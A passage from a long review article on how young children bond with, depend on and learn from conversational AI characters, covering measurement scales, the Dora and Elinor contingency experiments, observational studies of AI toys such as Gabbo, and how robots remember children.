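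Parents see bedtime, tantrums over a lost toy and months of play, which a researcher visiting a school doesn't. But they can't see what the child believes, and they may mistake a phase of loud enthusiasm for deep attachment. A child can report feelings that her parent has missed, but a 4-year-old's answer depends on how she understood the question, what happened that morning and whether she wants to please the adult asking. Her answers are also less consistent from one question to the next. Parent and child reports are probably best treated as measures of different things, and averaging them when they disagree won't give an accurate measure of the bond.

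### What the older scales leave out

In *Are Measures of Children's Parasocial Relationships Ready for Conversational AI?*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2025) reviewed how researchers had measured these bonds and concluded that the existing tools are poorly suited to conversational AI. The review covers 24 studies from 1976 to 2024, according to a summary in *Enterprise AI Analysis* by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI. About half of the studies relied on parents.

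One complaint is that the measures take little account of age. The studies covered children aged 6 months to 16 years, often with items adapted from adult scales, and the reliability of the social realism items varied considerably with age. If a question works poorly at 4 and well at 9, the scores at the two ages aren't comparable, which is a serious problem for any claim that bonds weaken as children grow up.

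The scales also tend to cover only one favourite character and to treat the bond as a positive friendship, which leaves out a mentor, a romantic partner or an enemy the child enjoys fighting. Evidence from teenagers supports this criticism. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied 4,172 users of the official Character.AI group on Discord, a chat platform. Half were aged 13 to 17, and 59% of users created their own characters. Character.AI users can keep chats going with any number of characters, and the seven types they discussed included the Soother, the Trickster and the Dark Soul. Some young people use a chatbot as a game or an interactive diary. These were among the most involved users of one platform, so their habits may be unusual, but a scale based on the question "is it your friend?" would miss or misclassify the bonds many of them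 have. It is not known whether 5-year-olds also form bonds with several characters.

The most basic gap is reciprocity, which scales made for television didn't need to measure because a television character doesn't know the child. Some researchers have used the number of exchanges with a chatbot to measure parasocial interaction, but this confuses how much a child uses the chatbot with how she experiences it. Banks thinks the word "parasocial" itself encourages researchers to define their variables badly. Namvarpour and colleagues similarly argue that concepts made for other relationships don't fully capture what teenagers do with companion chatbots, which includes setting up the character's identity.

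The robot researchers had already partly filled this gap. Kory Westlund and colleagues asked children aged 4 to 7 whether the robot really liked them, a question about perceived reciprocity. For a fuller measure, researchers could ask children whether the toy would notice if they were away, or whether it can tell them from their siblings. The review's recommendation to follow up children's answers about pretend play is especially useful here, because a ticked box can't distinguish a girl who believes her bear will miss her from one who is pretending.

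Blake and colleagues also recommend the Network of Relationships Inventory, a questionnaire with the same questions about several people in a child's life. This would show how the child's relationship with an AI character compares with their relationships with friends and parents. The circles task is meant to allow the same comparison, using one picture for each relationship.

### Strength of bond and dependence

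None of the scales described so far measures dependence. A 6-year-old who adores a talking toy and tells it about her day would score high on closeness, but she isn't dependent on it if she can leave it at home without complaint. A 15-year-old may feel little affection for a chatbot and still be unable to stop opening it at two in the morning. Hours of use don't show dependence either, since a child may spend a long evening on storytelling as a hobby.

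Researchers who study dependence often start from a list of six features of behavioural addiction. The activity dominates the person's thoughts (salience), and they use it to change their mood (mood change). They need more of it for the same effect (tolerance) and feel bad without it (withdrawal). It clashes with other people or duties (conflict), and they return to it after trying to quit (relapse). *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) applied this list to 318 posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Of the six features, only mood change looks much like an item from a closeness scale.

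The list is useful for describing cases, but it isn't a scale. The posts can't show how common dependence is, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". The researchers also cite other scholars who warn that heavy use does no harm unless it causes distress or interferes with daily life.

Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, later developed a five-question scale for minors, intended to separate emotional dependence from time spent and from use for practical tasks. *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots* gives a fuller account. The researchers randomly split a sample of 5,855 Chinese adolescents, using one half to find the scale's structure and the other to test it. Such an independent check is very difficult with a sample of 58 families. The five questions formed a single factor with an alpha of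 0.89, and the structure held for both sexes and across school stages.

The scale by Wei and colleagues measures how far adolescents rely on chatbots for comfort, emotional relief and a sense of being understood. This overlaps with Bond and Calvert's measure of attachment. A 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot after a bad day, feels better and goes to bed could score fairly high, even though the chatbot isn't displacing anything else in her life and she could stop if she liked. Wei and colleagues propose the scale for screening as well as research, but screening would require a threshold tested against outcomes such as lost sleep or failed attempts to stop. A high alpha only shows that answers to the five items correlate with one another.

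Researchers in Spain tested another scale with 1,905 pupils aged 11 to 14, but it measures the fear of being without AI for schoolwork. There seems to be no established scale of dependence on AI characters for children under 11, and shortening a teenager's questionnaire wouldn't produce one. Questions about relapse, for instance, only make sense if a child controls her own access, and a 4-year-old doesn't if her father can put the toy on a high shelf.

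For a child that young, a parent's diary may be more informative than an interview. Her parent can note whether she stops when asked, goes to sleep without the toy and still plays with her brother. For teenagers, an interview may be more informative. Earlier studies cited by Namvarpour, Brofsky and their co-authors found that teenagers rarely tell their families about their chatbot use, and that parents overestimate the safeguards. A parent questionnaire about a 15-year-old would therefore miss much of the teenager's chatbot use.

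## Characters that reply: what conversation adds to learning

Unlike Dora on television, a socially contingent character can respond to the answer a child actually gave. This should help the child learn, because waiting for a reply gives her a reason to keep paying attention. She also has to put her answer into words, and she finds out at once if it was wrong.

In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children’s Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which parents asked preschoolers questions during videos that taught new words. The children learned most when the parents also corrected their answers, less when the parents asked the same questions but gave only generic feedback, and least when the children watched without any dialogue.

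A reply can be contingent in its timing, its content or both. In 2017 Carter and colleagues changed the timing of *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* for children aged 3 to 5. Children answered 35% of Mickey's questions in the original programme, where he praises the viewer ten seconds after asking a question. They answered 73% when a hidden experimenter triggered the praise as soon as they finished speaking. *Contingent interaction with a television character promotes children's science learning and engagement* (Xu, Vigil and colleagues, 2022) reports that making the content of the reply fit as well did not raise the rate further. But content does seem to affect the course of a conversation. In experiments reviewed in *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants and toddlers*, two-year-olds were more likely to stay on a topic when a toy robot's replies were relevant to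 it. A character also needs relevant content to correct a child's mistake, such as adding 3 and 1 to get 5.

### One sum, two versions of Dora

Calvert and colleagues built their game with a talking Dora around the "add one" rule, that adding one to a number gives the next number. The child helps Dora shop for her cousin Diego's birthday party by counting items as they come down a conveyor belt. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden experimenter chose Dora's replies from a preset menu.

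Suppose the problem is 3 plus 1. Three balloons come down the belt together and drop into a bag. One more follows, and Dora asks, "What does 3 and 1 make?" The child says "five".

If Dora is contingent, Swiper, a thieving fox, grabs the balloons, and Dora encourages the child to try again. The three balloons come back more slowly, flashing to show that they belong together, and then the single one follows. If the child is wrong again, the balloons arrive one at a time, and Dora counts them with her, pausing to let her say each number first. If that fails too, Dora's monkey friend Boots says the answer is four, and the child can repeat it and move on.

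The non-contingent Dora asks the same question in the same voice. When the child says "five", Dora says, "Let's get a new bag," as she would have if the child had said "four" or nothing.

### Three studies with Dora

Calvert and colleagues ran three studies at childcare centres around Washington with 217 children, whose average age was 4.87 years. Almost all had college-educated parents. The main analyses left out children who solved every problem on the first attempt, since they already knew the rule.

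In the first study, all 50 children played with the contingent Dora, so there was no random assignment. Before the game, they rated their friendship with Dora from 1 to 5 by pointing to smiley faces. For each extra point, children reached the right answer almost six seconds sooner on average. Children who replied to more of Dora's maths questions were also faster. Both patterns recurred among children who played with the contingent Dora in the later studies.

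The link between maths talk and speed partly reflects how speed was measured. A child's time included any retries, and the hidden operator waited about 7 to 10 seconds when a child said nothing, so staying silent made a child slower. The friendship ratings don't have this problem, but the children took no maths test before the game. Those who were fonder of Dora may already have been better at sums, or more comfortable talking to a screen.

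In the second study, Calvert and colleagues randomly assigned 94 children to play with Dora or to play a version without characters, in which a woman's voice asked the questions and gave contingent replies. The two groups were equally fast. An experimenter then tested whether the children could use the rule away from the screen, which young children often find hard. For example, she put three stickers in a bag, added one more and asked how many there were. Children who had played with Dora solved on average 0.49 more of the four problems than those who had only heard the voice.

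Calvert and colleagues suggest that Dora helped because children know her both on screen and as a toy, which could connect the two settings. But the version without characters also lacked Dora's voice and the story about Diego, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

The third study randomly assigned 73 children to the contingent or non-contingent version of Dora. Children with the contingent Dora solved, on average, 0.68 more of the four problems with real objects. They also answered 92% of Dora's maths questions with a number, compared with 70% in the other group. One child said, "She's talking to me!"

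The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, to test whether this talk explained the learning. About 0.25 of a 0.65-problem advantage passed through the children's talk about maths. But the researchers did not assign children to talk more, and a child who understands the sums has more to say about them, so understanding may have led to the talk. The contingent game also offered second and third attempts and lasted nearly ten minutes instead of seven. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra practice.

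Calvert and colleagues randomised whether Dora appeared and whether she replied, but not how strongly children bonded with her. Georgetown University's *Study Finds Children’s Math Learning Improves by Interacting with Intelligent Characters* (2019) suggests that children's feelings for the character "increased their mastery" of early maths, but the studies show only that children who were fonder of her solved the problems faster.

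### Replacing the hidden operator

Calvert told Education Week that a fully automated Dora would be very expensive, partly because speech recognisers had trouble with children's voices. Ying Xu's group automated simpler conversations. Their software turned the child's answer into text, sorted it into one of several categories the researchers had prepared, and played the reply written for that category, rather than composing a new one as a language model does.

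In *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared a story-reading smart speaker with an adult in an experiment with 90 children aged 3 to 6. Conversation with the smart speaker helped the children understand the story as much as conversation with the adult did. The children spoke more intelligibly to the smart speaker, but they gave the adult longer, more varied and more relevant answers, especially when a question required some thought.

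A second experiment separated the effect of the partner from that of the dialogue. Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children’s story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, worked with 117 children, again aged 3 to 6. The children looked through a picture book about three bears who break their mother's seashell and set out to find another, while a speaker or an adult read it to them. The reader either simply read the story or also asked nine questions and responded to the answers. The children's average scores on a comprehension test, out of 23, were:

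| Reader | Story with dialogue | Story only |
|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Adult | 11.2 | 9.9 |

After adjustment for differences such as age and vocabulary, dialogue raised comprehension by 0.51 standard deviations, and the effect did not differ significantly between partners. Part of the gain from dialogue with the speaker came through the children's talk about the story, much as the gain from the contingent Dora came through talk about maths.

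The adult had to follow the speaker's script, though, so the study didn't compare the speaker with a parent who can pick up a child's own question and pursue it. The children also had large vocabularies for their age, with a median score at about the 83rd percentile. In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues used the same four-group design with 148 children from less resourced families in Beijing, who were just under 6 on average. The chatbot again gave support comparable to a person's, but the children whose comprehension improved were those with stronger language skills. Children who can't follow the chatbot's questions probably get little from its replies.

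Xu's group then studied television, using a conversational version of Elinor, the rabbit who leads the science series *Elinor Wonders Why*. In the first trial, they randomly assigned 77 children aged 4 to 6 to watch an episode about how bees make honey, either as broadcast or in a version where Elinor asked nine questions and replied to the children's answers. The conversational group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on a science test, a result on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

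These children looked at the screen less, 74% of the time compared with 87%. Most of the difference came during the conversations, when they tended to look away while thinking of an answer. Looking at the screen is therefore a poor measure of attention when a character asks questions. The software put 86% of answers in the right category, and its mistakes led to generic replies. The 4-year-olds answered 68% of Elinor's questions, compared with 93% for the 6-year-olds.

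The first trial had no group that heard the questions without replies tailored to their answers, so the questions alone could have produced the gain. In the later trial, Xu and colleagues added this group. They randomly assigned 246 children aged 4 to 7, nearly all Hispanic or Latino, to one of three versions of two episodes. The first version was the ordinary broadcast. In the second, Elinor asked questions, waited for a fixed time and gave a generic response. In the third, her replies depended on the child's answers.

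In one scene, Elinor has tried different ways of making a cardboard car go faster and asks the child what worked. If the child says the colour, Elinor reminds the child that they changed the colour, added a cupholder and streamlined the shape, and asks which change made the car faster. If the child is wrong again, Elinor explains the answer.

Children who got fitting replies scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who watched the broadcast, and 0.16 higher than those who got generic responses. The second difference was only just significant (p = 0.046), and lost significance (p = 0.06) when the researchers put back four children with very low scores. The evidence that fitting replies kept children talking was clearer. The groups did not differ significantly in how many children answered the first question. After that, the odds of an answer rose by about 5% with each question when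 Elinor's replies fitted, and fell slightly when they didn't. The children seem to have noticed whether she was responding to them.

A further trial led by Xu will test whether such gains last. Overdeck Family Foundation's *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Enhanced Interactive STEM Media on Early Childhood Science Learning* describes a design in which about 200 children aged 4 to 8 watch at home and take tests immediately afterwards and again a month later. The trial compares conversational episodes with ordinary broadcasts, so it won't separate the effect of the replies from that of the questions.

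There is still little evidence on how children learn from characters that use a language model to reply, and the results for scripted replies may not apply to them. A language model can respond to an answer that no researcher predicted, but it can also give a wrong explanation that a science adviser would have removed from a script. Young children may not notice such errors. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants, Teachers, and Peers?* (2026), children aged 4 to 6 preferred to get scientific information from voice assistants, and trusted their explanations more than those of classmates or teachers.

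### Does small talk help?

Many responsive characters chat with a child before teaching her anything. Justine Cassell builds "virtual peers", animated children who talk and work with real ones, and has argued that the rapport created by small talk supports learning. Calvert's group found no such benefit. Calvert suggested in *Socializing Artificial Intelligence* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019) that small talk may help children get to know a new character but add little when they already have a relationship with one, as with Dora.

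This explanation assumes that the children in the Dora studies were already attached to her. But they rated their friendship with her at only about 3.5 out of 5, and at most 7% of parents in any study named her as their child's favourite character.

The two groups also tested different things. Cassell's side of the argument relies partly on a 2018 study by Finkelstein, which Calvert and colleagues summarise. Low-income African American children in the second and third grades, typically aged 7 to 9, talked about science with a virtual peer operated by a hidden person. With some children, the peer chatted in African American dialect and switched to standard American English for science, while with others it used standard English throughout. Rapport and scientific reasoning improved more with the peer that switched. Because both versions made small talk, the experiment shows that how a character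 chats can matter, but not that chatting is better than going straight to the lesson.

Calvert's group didn't test that either, because every version of the game included small talk. They did measure how often children sensibly answered questions such as "What is your favorite color balloon?", and children who answered more of these questions did not learn more. But a child can name a colour without feeling any rapport, so this is weak evidence against Cassell's view. Xu's experiments don't settle the matter, because all the children in the four-group story experiment chatted with their reading partner beforehand.

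*Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* comes closer to a direct test of rapport. An experimenter operated Tega, the storytelling robot, for 86 children aged 3 to 8. The researchers varied whether the robot adapted its speech to the child's and whether the child was told that it had trouble hearing. Children who got both used more of the story's target words when they retold it. This suggests that building rapport can help children learn, at least from a character they have just met. However, neither technique is the same as asking about a child's favourite colour.

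### Robots that were too sociable

A character's social behaviour can also hinder learning. In 2015 Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme used Nao, a small humanoid robot, to teach prime numbers to children aged 7 and 8. *The Child Factor in Child-Robot Interaction* (Rudenko, Rudenko and colleagues, 2024) lists 45 British schoolchildren in the study, who each had one 10- to 15-minute session with a robot that ran without a hidden operator. Children learned a significant amount when the robot only followed the teaching strategy, but not when it added social and adaptive behaviour to the same strategy.

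In 2020, Konijn and Hoorn found a narrower version of this effect among 86 children in Hong Kong, aged 8 to 10, who practised their times tables with a robot in three five-minute sessions. Children who were below average at multiplication benefited more from a neutral robot than from a sociable one.

Under Fisch's capacity model, a familiar television character leaves a child more attention for the lesson, but a sociable robot could leave her less, because its gaze, gestures and friendly remarks all take some effort to follow. Xu and colleagues cite the prime-number study in support of this concern and point out that a smart speaker has no body language to distract a child. The explanation also fits the Hong Kong result, since a child who finds multiplication difficult has the least attention to spare.

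But a livelier robot can also help children learn. In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, a robot read a picture book to 45 children with an average age of 5, in either a flat voice or one that conveyed the story's suspense and surprise. Children who heard the expressive voice kept closer to the robot's story when they retold it, and told longer versions several weeks later. The results could conflict because an expressive voice draws attention to the story, while a friendly gesture in the middle of a sum may draw attention to the robot. However, the children in this study were also younger, and the task was easier to enliven than arithmetic.

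### The bond, the reply or the lesson

The bond is the least certain source of the learning gain. In the first Elinor trial, children who talked with her learned more than those who only watched, but they were no more attached to her, with average attachment scores of 2.82 and 2.81 out of 4. The smart speaker helped children as much as an adult did, although it had no face and did not come from a television series.

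One result from the second Dora study also casts doubt on the link between friendship and speed. Children who felt closer to Dora tended to solve the problems faster (p = 0.052), but more than half the children in that analysis had played the version without her. Feeling close to Dora may therefore have partly reflected something else, such as enthusiasm for cartoons or confidence with adults.

The bond could still matter. Dora's presence did help children use the rule with real objects, and Xu and colleagues measured attachment with only two questions after a single episode, which gave it little time to develop.

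The evidence for contingent replies is better because several experiments randomised them. In the larger Elinor trial, adding questions to the broadcast raised scores by 0.17 standard deviations, and making the replies fit the answers added another 0.16, so about half the total gain came from the questions alone. The rest depended on replies that taught part of the lesson, since Elinor's hints and explanations followed a science curriculum. Prompt, friendly replies about the child's favourite colour would have been just as contingent, but they would not have taught the child about streamlined cars.

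The best-supported explanation is that children learn from good questions and from replies that address their particular mistakes. To test whether the bond also helps, researchers could let some children get to know a new character over several weeks, as Gola and colleagues did with DoDo, and introduce it to others only at the lesson. Half of each group would then get contingent replies and half would not.

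## AI toys in young children's play

The characters in Calvert's and Xu's experiments had a lesson to teach and gave replies that researchers had written in advance. An AI toy usually has no lesson to teach, and its language model generates a reply when a child offers the toy pretend tea, tells it a secret or orders it to bed.

Few researchers have watched young children play with AI toys. For *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys*, a University of Cambridge team searched four databases for studies of generative AI toys for children aged 5 and under. Only seven of the 346 results qualified, and the review found little or no evidence in them about the toys' effects on development, education or mental health. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, adds that all seven date from 2019 to 2022, before large language models became common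 in consumer products.

### Fourteen children and Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson, of the Cambridge team, then observed children directly. They filmed 14 children aged 3 to 5 meeting Gabbo, a soft toy robot made by Curio, for the first time at London children's centres. WIRED's *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys* (2026) dates the sessions to spring 2025. The researchers interviewed each child and a parent afterwards, using a drawing activity to give the child something to talk about.

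Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it, according to the University of Cambridge's March 2026 announcement of the results, *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. One suggested a game of hide-and-seek. *A super-duper awesome pet*, the paper on the play sessions, reports that the children were also curious about what the toy could perceive and wanted other people to join in.

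Gabbo's replies often didn't fit what children had said. When a 5-year-old told the toy that they loved it, it answered with a reminder to keep to "the guidelines provided". It misheard a 3-year-old who said "I'm sad" and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." Goodacre and Gibson note that this may have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant. When a 3-year-old offered it an imaginary present, Gabbo said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. Spichak writes that when another child told Gabbo it was time to go to sleep, the toy said it did not sleep. Several children became visibly frustrated when Gabbo seemed not to be listening.

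Many parents and educators worried that children would form parasocial relationships with AI toys, and the university's account presents children's hugs and declarations of love as support for that worry. Goodacre more cautiously points out that the children may have been using their imaginations. Preschoolers also kiss teddy bears that can't respond, and a first meeting can't show whether a bond will last.

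The team also surveyed early years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. In the survey, 69% said their sector needed more guidance on AI, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable information about its safety for young children. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that participants thought the toys might have a role in language and communication but considered friendship inappropriate. Designers may find it hard to support language without encouraging friendship, because a toy that converses well enough to expand a child's vocabulary will probably also seem friendly.

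### From curiosity to insults

Older children were rougher with the same company's toys. In October 2025, Dangol and colleagues at the University of Washington held two design sessions with eight children aged 6 to 11. Small groups played with Gabbo, Grem or Grok, three Curio toys with the same conversational abilities but different personas. The children then completed comic strips about what might happen next with such a toy.

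At first the children treated the toy like a new classmate, asking its name, birthday and favourite colour. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and one of them, a girl, hugged it. She was also disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time. A boy tickled his toy's toes, but nothing happened.

Then the conversations began to fail. The toy stopped only for the exact command "go to sleep", so when a boy told it "Go to bed", it suggested more things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". A girl asked for a story and then told the toy to continue, but it either stayed silent or asked, "What would you like to do today?" When asked for music, the toy sometimes told children to use Curio's mobile app, which two boys described as advertising.

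Before giving up, the children repeated themselves, spoke louder, held the toy closer, shook it and banged it on the head. One pair told it, "Stop. You're arrested." When that failed too, they waited for the toy to offer something funny and asked for a joke, which worked for a moment.

Children also tested what the toys knew. One boy asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5" and cheered when the toy didn't understand. Another thought it was "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". The toys handled teasing poorly. When a boy said he was smarter than the toy, it agreed that he was really smart, and he dismissed it as "fake". Children called the toys ugly, dumb and evil, and joked about throwing one into the ocean. The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. When one boy repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok, the toy misheard this as "killing rocks" and carried on with unrelated information.

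Dangol and colleagues think this cheerfulness encouraged the children to go further, because nothing they said had consequences. They worry that toys like this could teach children that such behaviour is acceptable. The order of events fits the first claim, but the study had no comparison toy that objected to insults. The children were also playing in groups, where an insult can get a laugh, and the researchers had invited them to list what they disliked. An ordinary doll doesn't object to being thrown either, and pretend aggression is a familiar part of childhood play. No one has yet tested whether a voice that apologises makes a difference.

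### Toys that children designed

In both studies, a company had decided the toy's character. *If My Toy Could Talk* (October 2026) describes a two-week summer-school workshop in which 76 children aged 7 to 9 made talking versions of toys they already knew. The toys themselves stayed silent, and each child instead uploaded a photograph of the toy to a school computer, described its job, personality and rules, and then typed or spoke to a chatbot that played the toy.

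Of the 71 children whose designs the researchers could classify by type of toy, 29 designed one to help or care for people, such as by doing chores or assisting with homework. Sixteen wanted a toy that would offer company or emotional support, and another 16 wanted a partner for play or adventure. Two-thirds described a warm personality, with words such as "kind" and "friendly", but few mentioned intelligence. The most common rule, from 41 children, was that the toy should not be rude, mean or a bully, although these children were about the same age as some of those who insulted Grok.

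Once the toy could answer, the children questioned it closely. They used about 61% of their 2,539 messages to test it, most often on who it was or what it knew. They tested how it felt about them or whether it would be their friend in only 62 messages, with questions such as "Do you like me?", but these came from 24 of the 68 children whose conversations the researchers analysed.

The researchers identified 58 episodes in which a toy's behaviour clashed with what a child expected. In 36 of them, the toy forgot or contradicted something about itself or an earlier conversation. In 12, it misunderstood, refused or ignored the child. Children usually tried to correct the toy by talking to it. When a toy declined to make one child happy, the child told it, "listen yes you can". Children went back and changed the toy's settings in only three episodes, and gave up in five.

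This persistence seems kinder than the behaviour in Washington, perhaps because the children had made these characters themselves. The setting also encouraged it, as teachers ran an activity called "AI Mistake Detectives", and on one day the software was programmed to insert factual errors into some replies. The chatbot ran on a small language model, so the number of mismatches doesn't reliably indicate how often a current commercial toy would fail.

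### Why pretend play and group play are hard

In pretend play, children treat an object, person or situation as something else, such as a cardboard box as a spaceship. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies that linked pretend play to greater social competence, though other researchers doubt that it causes broad gains in development. A toy that keeps breaking the pretence spoils the game and may also deprive the child of useful practice.

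Timing is part of the difficulty. A toy has to judge when a child has finished speaking, and a 4-year-old may stop halfway through a sentence to think or do something else. Children also interrupt, and Gabbo missed interruptions and talked over children, according to The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*. Once the toy has started a long reply, a child who has moved on to a new part of the game has to wait for it to finish.

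AI toys can also fail because they mishear speech. If the speech recogniser misses the word "sad", the language model can't respond to the child's sadness, even if it could have responded kindly to the word. In Common Sense Media's tests, AI toys missed some of what testers said and had trouble with different speech patterns.

Adding a second person makes this worse, because a transcript doesn't show who spoke unless additional software separates the voices. Suppose a father whispers, "Ask him if he's hungry," and his daughter says, "No, he's asleep." Without speaker labels, the two lines look like they came from one confused speaker. Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's. In the Washington sessions, Grem answered one girl's question but called her by another girl's name. Preschoolers often want a parent or friend to join in, so this problem affects ordinary play.

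The imaginary present shows how literal answers end a game. When a child holds out empty hands, everyone in the room can see that the present is pretend, but a toy that works only from sound can't. The reply "I can't open the present" is true of a toy without working hands, but it does nothing to continue the game.

However, language models don't have to answer this way. In the summer-school study, one child had given a toy shark a job at the Krusty Krab, the restaurant in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. When asked where its boss was, the shark replied that he was probably in his office counting his treasure. It had answered an earlier burger order with a joke rather than pretending to serve one, but it kept to the pretend setting. The child had described that setting in writing beforehand, whereas a 3-year-old invents one on the spot and may change it a minute later.

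Content filters, which block unsuitable conversation, can interrupt play too. Gabbo's reply to "I love you" reads like a safety notice meant for an adult user. A filter set to flag romantic talk could easily flag a preschooler's affection as well. Loosening the filters is risky because they already let some unsuitable talk through. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the filters of two toys became less reliable as conversations went on.

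### Protection, or comfort that doesn't come

Poor replies might protect children by making it harder to mistake the toy for a friend. The Washington sessions offer some support for this. The boy who called his toy "fake" had just seen that it didn't detect his mockery, and the girl who couldn't get her story concluded, "this thing does not work." In one of the comics, a toy gives away a child's secret. One boy drew himself throwing it in the trash, and a girl decided not to tell it any more secrets.

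Goodacre has the opposite concern, that a child may start telling the toy about feelings and needs instead of telling an adult. If the toy misunderstands, the child gets no comfort from it, and no adult knows that anything is wrong. Children have always confided in stuffed animals, but a silent toy lets them imagine a sympathetic answer. Gabbo's cheerful reply to "I'm sad" prevented that.

Both could happen to the same child, because affection for a toy is different from confidence in its replies. In Kory Westlund's study of children aged 4 to 7, the children became less sure over two months that the robot liked them, but felt no less close to it. A preschooler might likewise keep loving a toy that comforts her badly. The evidence for the protective reading also comes mainly from children aged 6 to 11, who were used to designing technology with researchers and criticised the toys in front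 of one another. A 3-year-old may not recognise a strange answer as a fault in the toy.

Neither study can settle this. The Cambridge children had one session with one toy, with adults nearby, and the Washington children had two sessions with one company's products. None of them had the toy at bedtime after a bad day. Researchers would need to follow families for months and record whom the child goes to when upset, and whether that changes after the toy replies badly. Until then, bad replies are a poor safeguard, since they can fail a child when she most needs a good answer, and a software update could remove them.

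### If the toys worked better

Better software would probably fix much of what frustrated these children. The Cambridge sessions took place in spring 2025, and language models have improved considerably since then. A toy that correctly recognized the words "I'm sad" could suggest finding a parent, and one that could tell voices apart could let a brother join the game.

But the same improvements would remove the failures that led some children to call the toy fake. R.J. Cross of the consumer group PIRG told WIRED that faults such as weak guardrails can be fixed, but that different problems arise when the technology "gets too good" and a toy offers to be a child's best friend. The educators in the Cambridge study had already objected to that role, and a fluent toy would be more convincing in it than Gabbo was.

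An AI toy could also take over the game. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) suggests that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", a rule that AI toys often break. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Jason Yip, who worked on the Washington study, called what these toys bring to play an "imitation of imagination". A more capable Gabbo might accept the 3-year-old's invisible present, tear off the paper and announce that there was a red fire engine inside. It would be playing along, but the child might have imagined something else in the box, so a better reply would be to ask what was inside.

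## Characters that remember the child

The London children met Gabbo only once, so the toy had no earlier meeting to bring up. Memory starts to matter at the second meeting, when a character that remembers the child can ask how her dog is instead of asking again whether she has one. Experiments with scripted robots suggest that memory does more to keep a bond from fading than to create one, though the evidence for children under 7 is limited.

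### How a character stores what a child says

A scripted robot remembers a child by inserting her earlier answers into prewritten lines. *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022) describes how Hero, a small humanoid robot, does this. Hero asks a child about her favourite animal, and the software picks "sheep" out of her answer and saves it in a database. At a later session, the software puts the word into a gap in a line that professional writers prepared. It can combine two answers, so a child who also likes purple may hear about a purple sheep. But Hero can only remember answers to questions the writers thought of asking.

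The software behind a language-model character can feed anything the child has said back to the model, so the character isn't limited to prepared questions. It usually includes the latest part of the conversation word for word. For older parts, it may save a short summary or search stored fragments for any that fit the current topic. A character without this long-term memory can still hold a sensible conversation. *M2HRI* (2026), which compared language-model robots with and without it, describes those without it as impersonal rather than broken.

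Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026), in *Not Forgotten*, explain the search step for a humanoid robot head called Kim. The software turns each fragment of conversation into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that fragments with similar meanings get similar lists. When somebody speaks to Kim, it converts the new sentence in the same way and ranks the stored fragments:

score = 50 × similarity + strength

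Similarity ranges from 0 to 1. Strength is higher for fragments that are recent, that the software has used often, or that express strong emotion. The highest-scoring fragments go into the model's instructions, with advice to use them naturally.

In an invented example, a girl told such a toy two days ago that she has a dog, and also that she cried when the dog was ill. Today she asks for a story about a puppy. The fact that she has a dog is slightly more similar to her request (0.60) than the illness is (0.57), so it gets 30 points for similarity and the illness gets 28.5. With Kim's settings, a two-day-old fragment that hasn't been used since gets 3.75 points for strength if it is neutral and about 5.6 if it is very emotional. The illness therefore has the higher total, 34.1 to 33.8, and the toy may bring up the day she cried. Aschenbrenner and colleagues added the emotional weighting to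 make recall more natural, but they didn't test it with children.

The simplest way for a character to use a stored fact is to repeat it to the child. The character can also use the fact to choose a topic, which the child may not notice, or build something new around it. For example, Hero told a child who liked risotto that it would try to cook some that night, and described the attempt at the next session. This last use makes the character seem to share the child's tastes.

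### One hour with PIPER

*Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* (Leite, Pereira and Lehman, 2017) describes a test of a robot's memory with 67 children aged 4 to 10. During an hour-long visit, each child had four short conversations with the robot, PIPER, between storytelling and games in other rooms. In this partly Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person moved PIPER's body and selected the menu option closest to what the child had said, while software stored the child's answers and produced the replies.

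In the control group, PIPER gave no sign of having met the child before and asked what she had just been doing. In the memory group, it welcomed her back and mentioned the activity she had come from. In a third group, PIPER also offered opinions that matched the child's, and at the end it guessed her favourite activity. It based these remarks on ratings she had given out of its sight and had never told it about.

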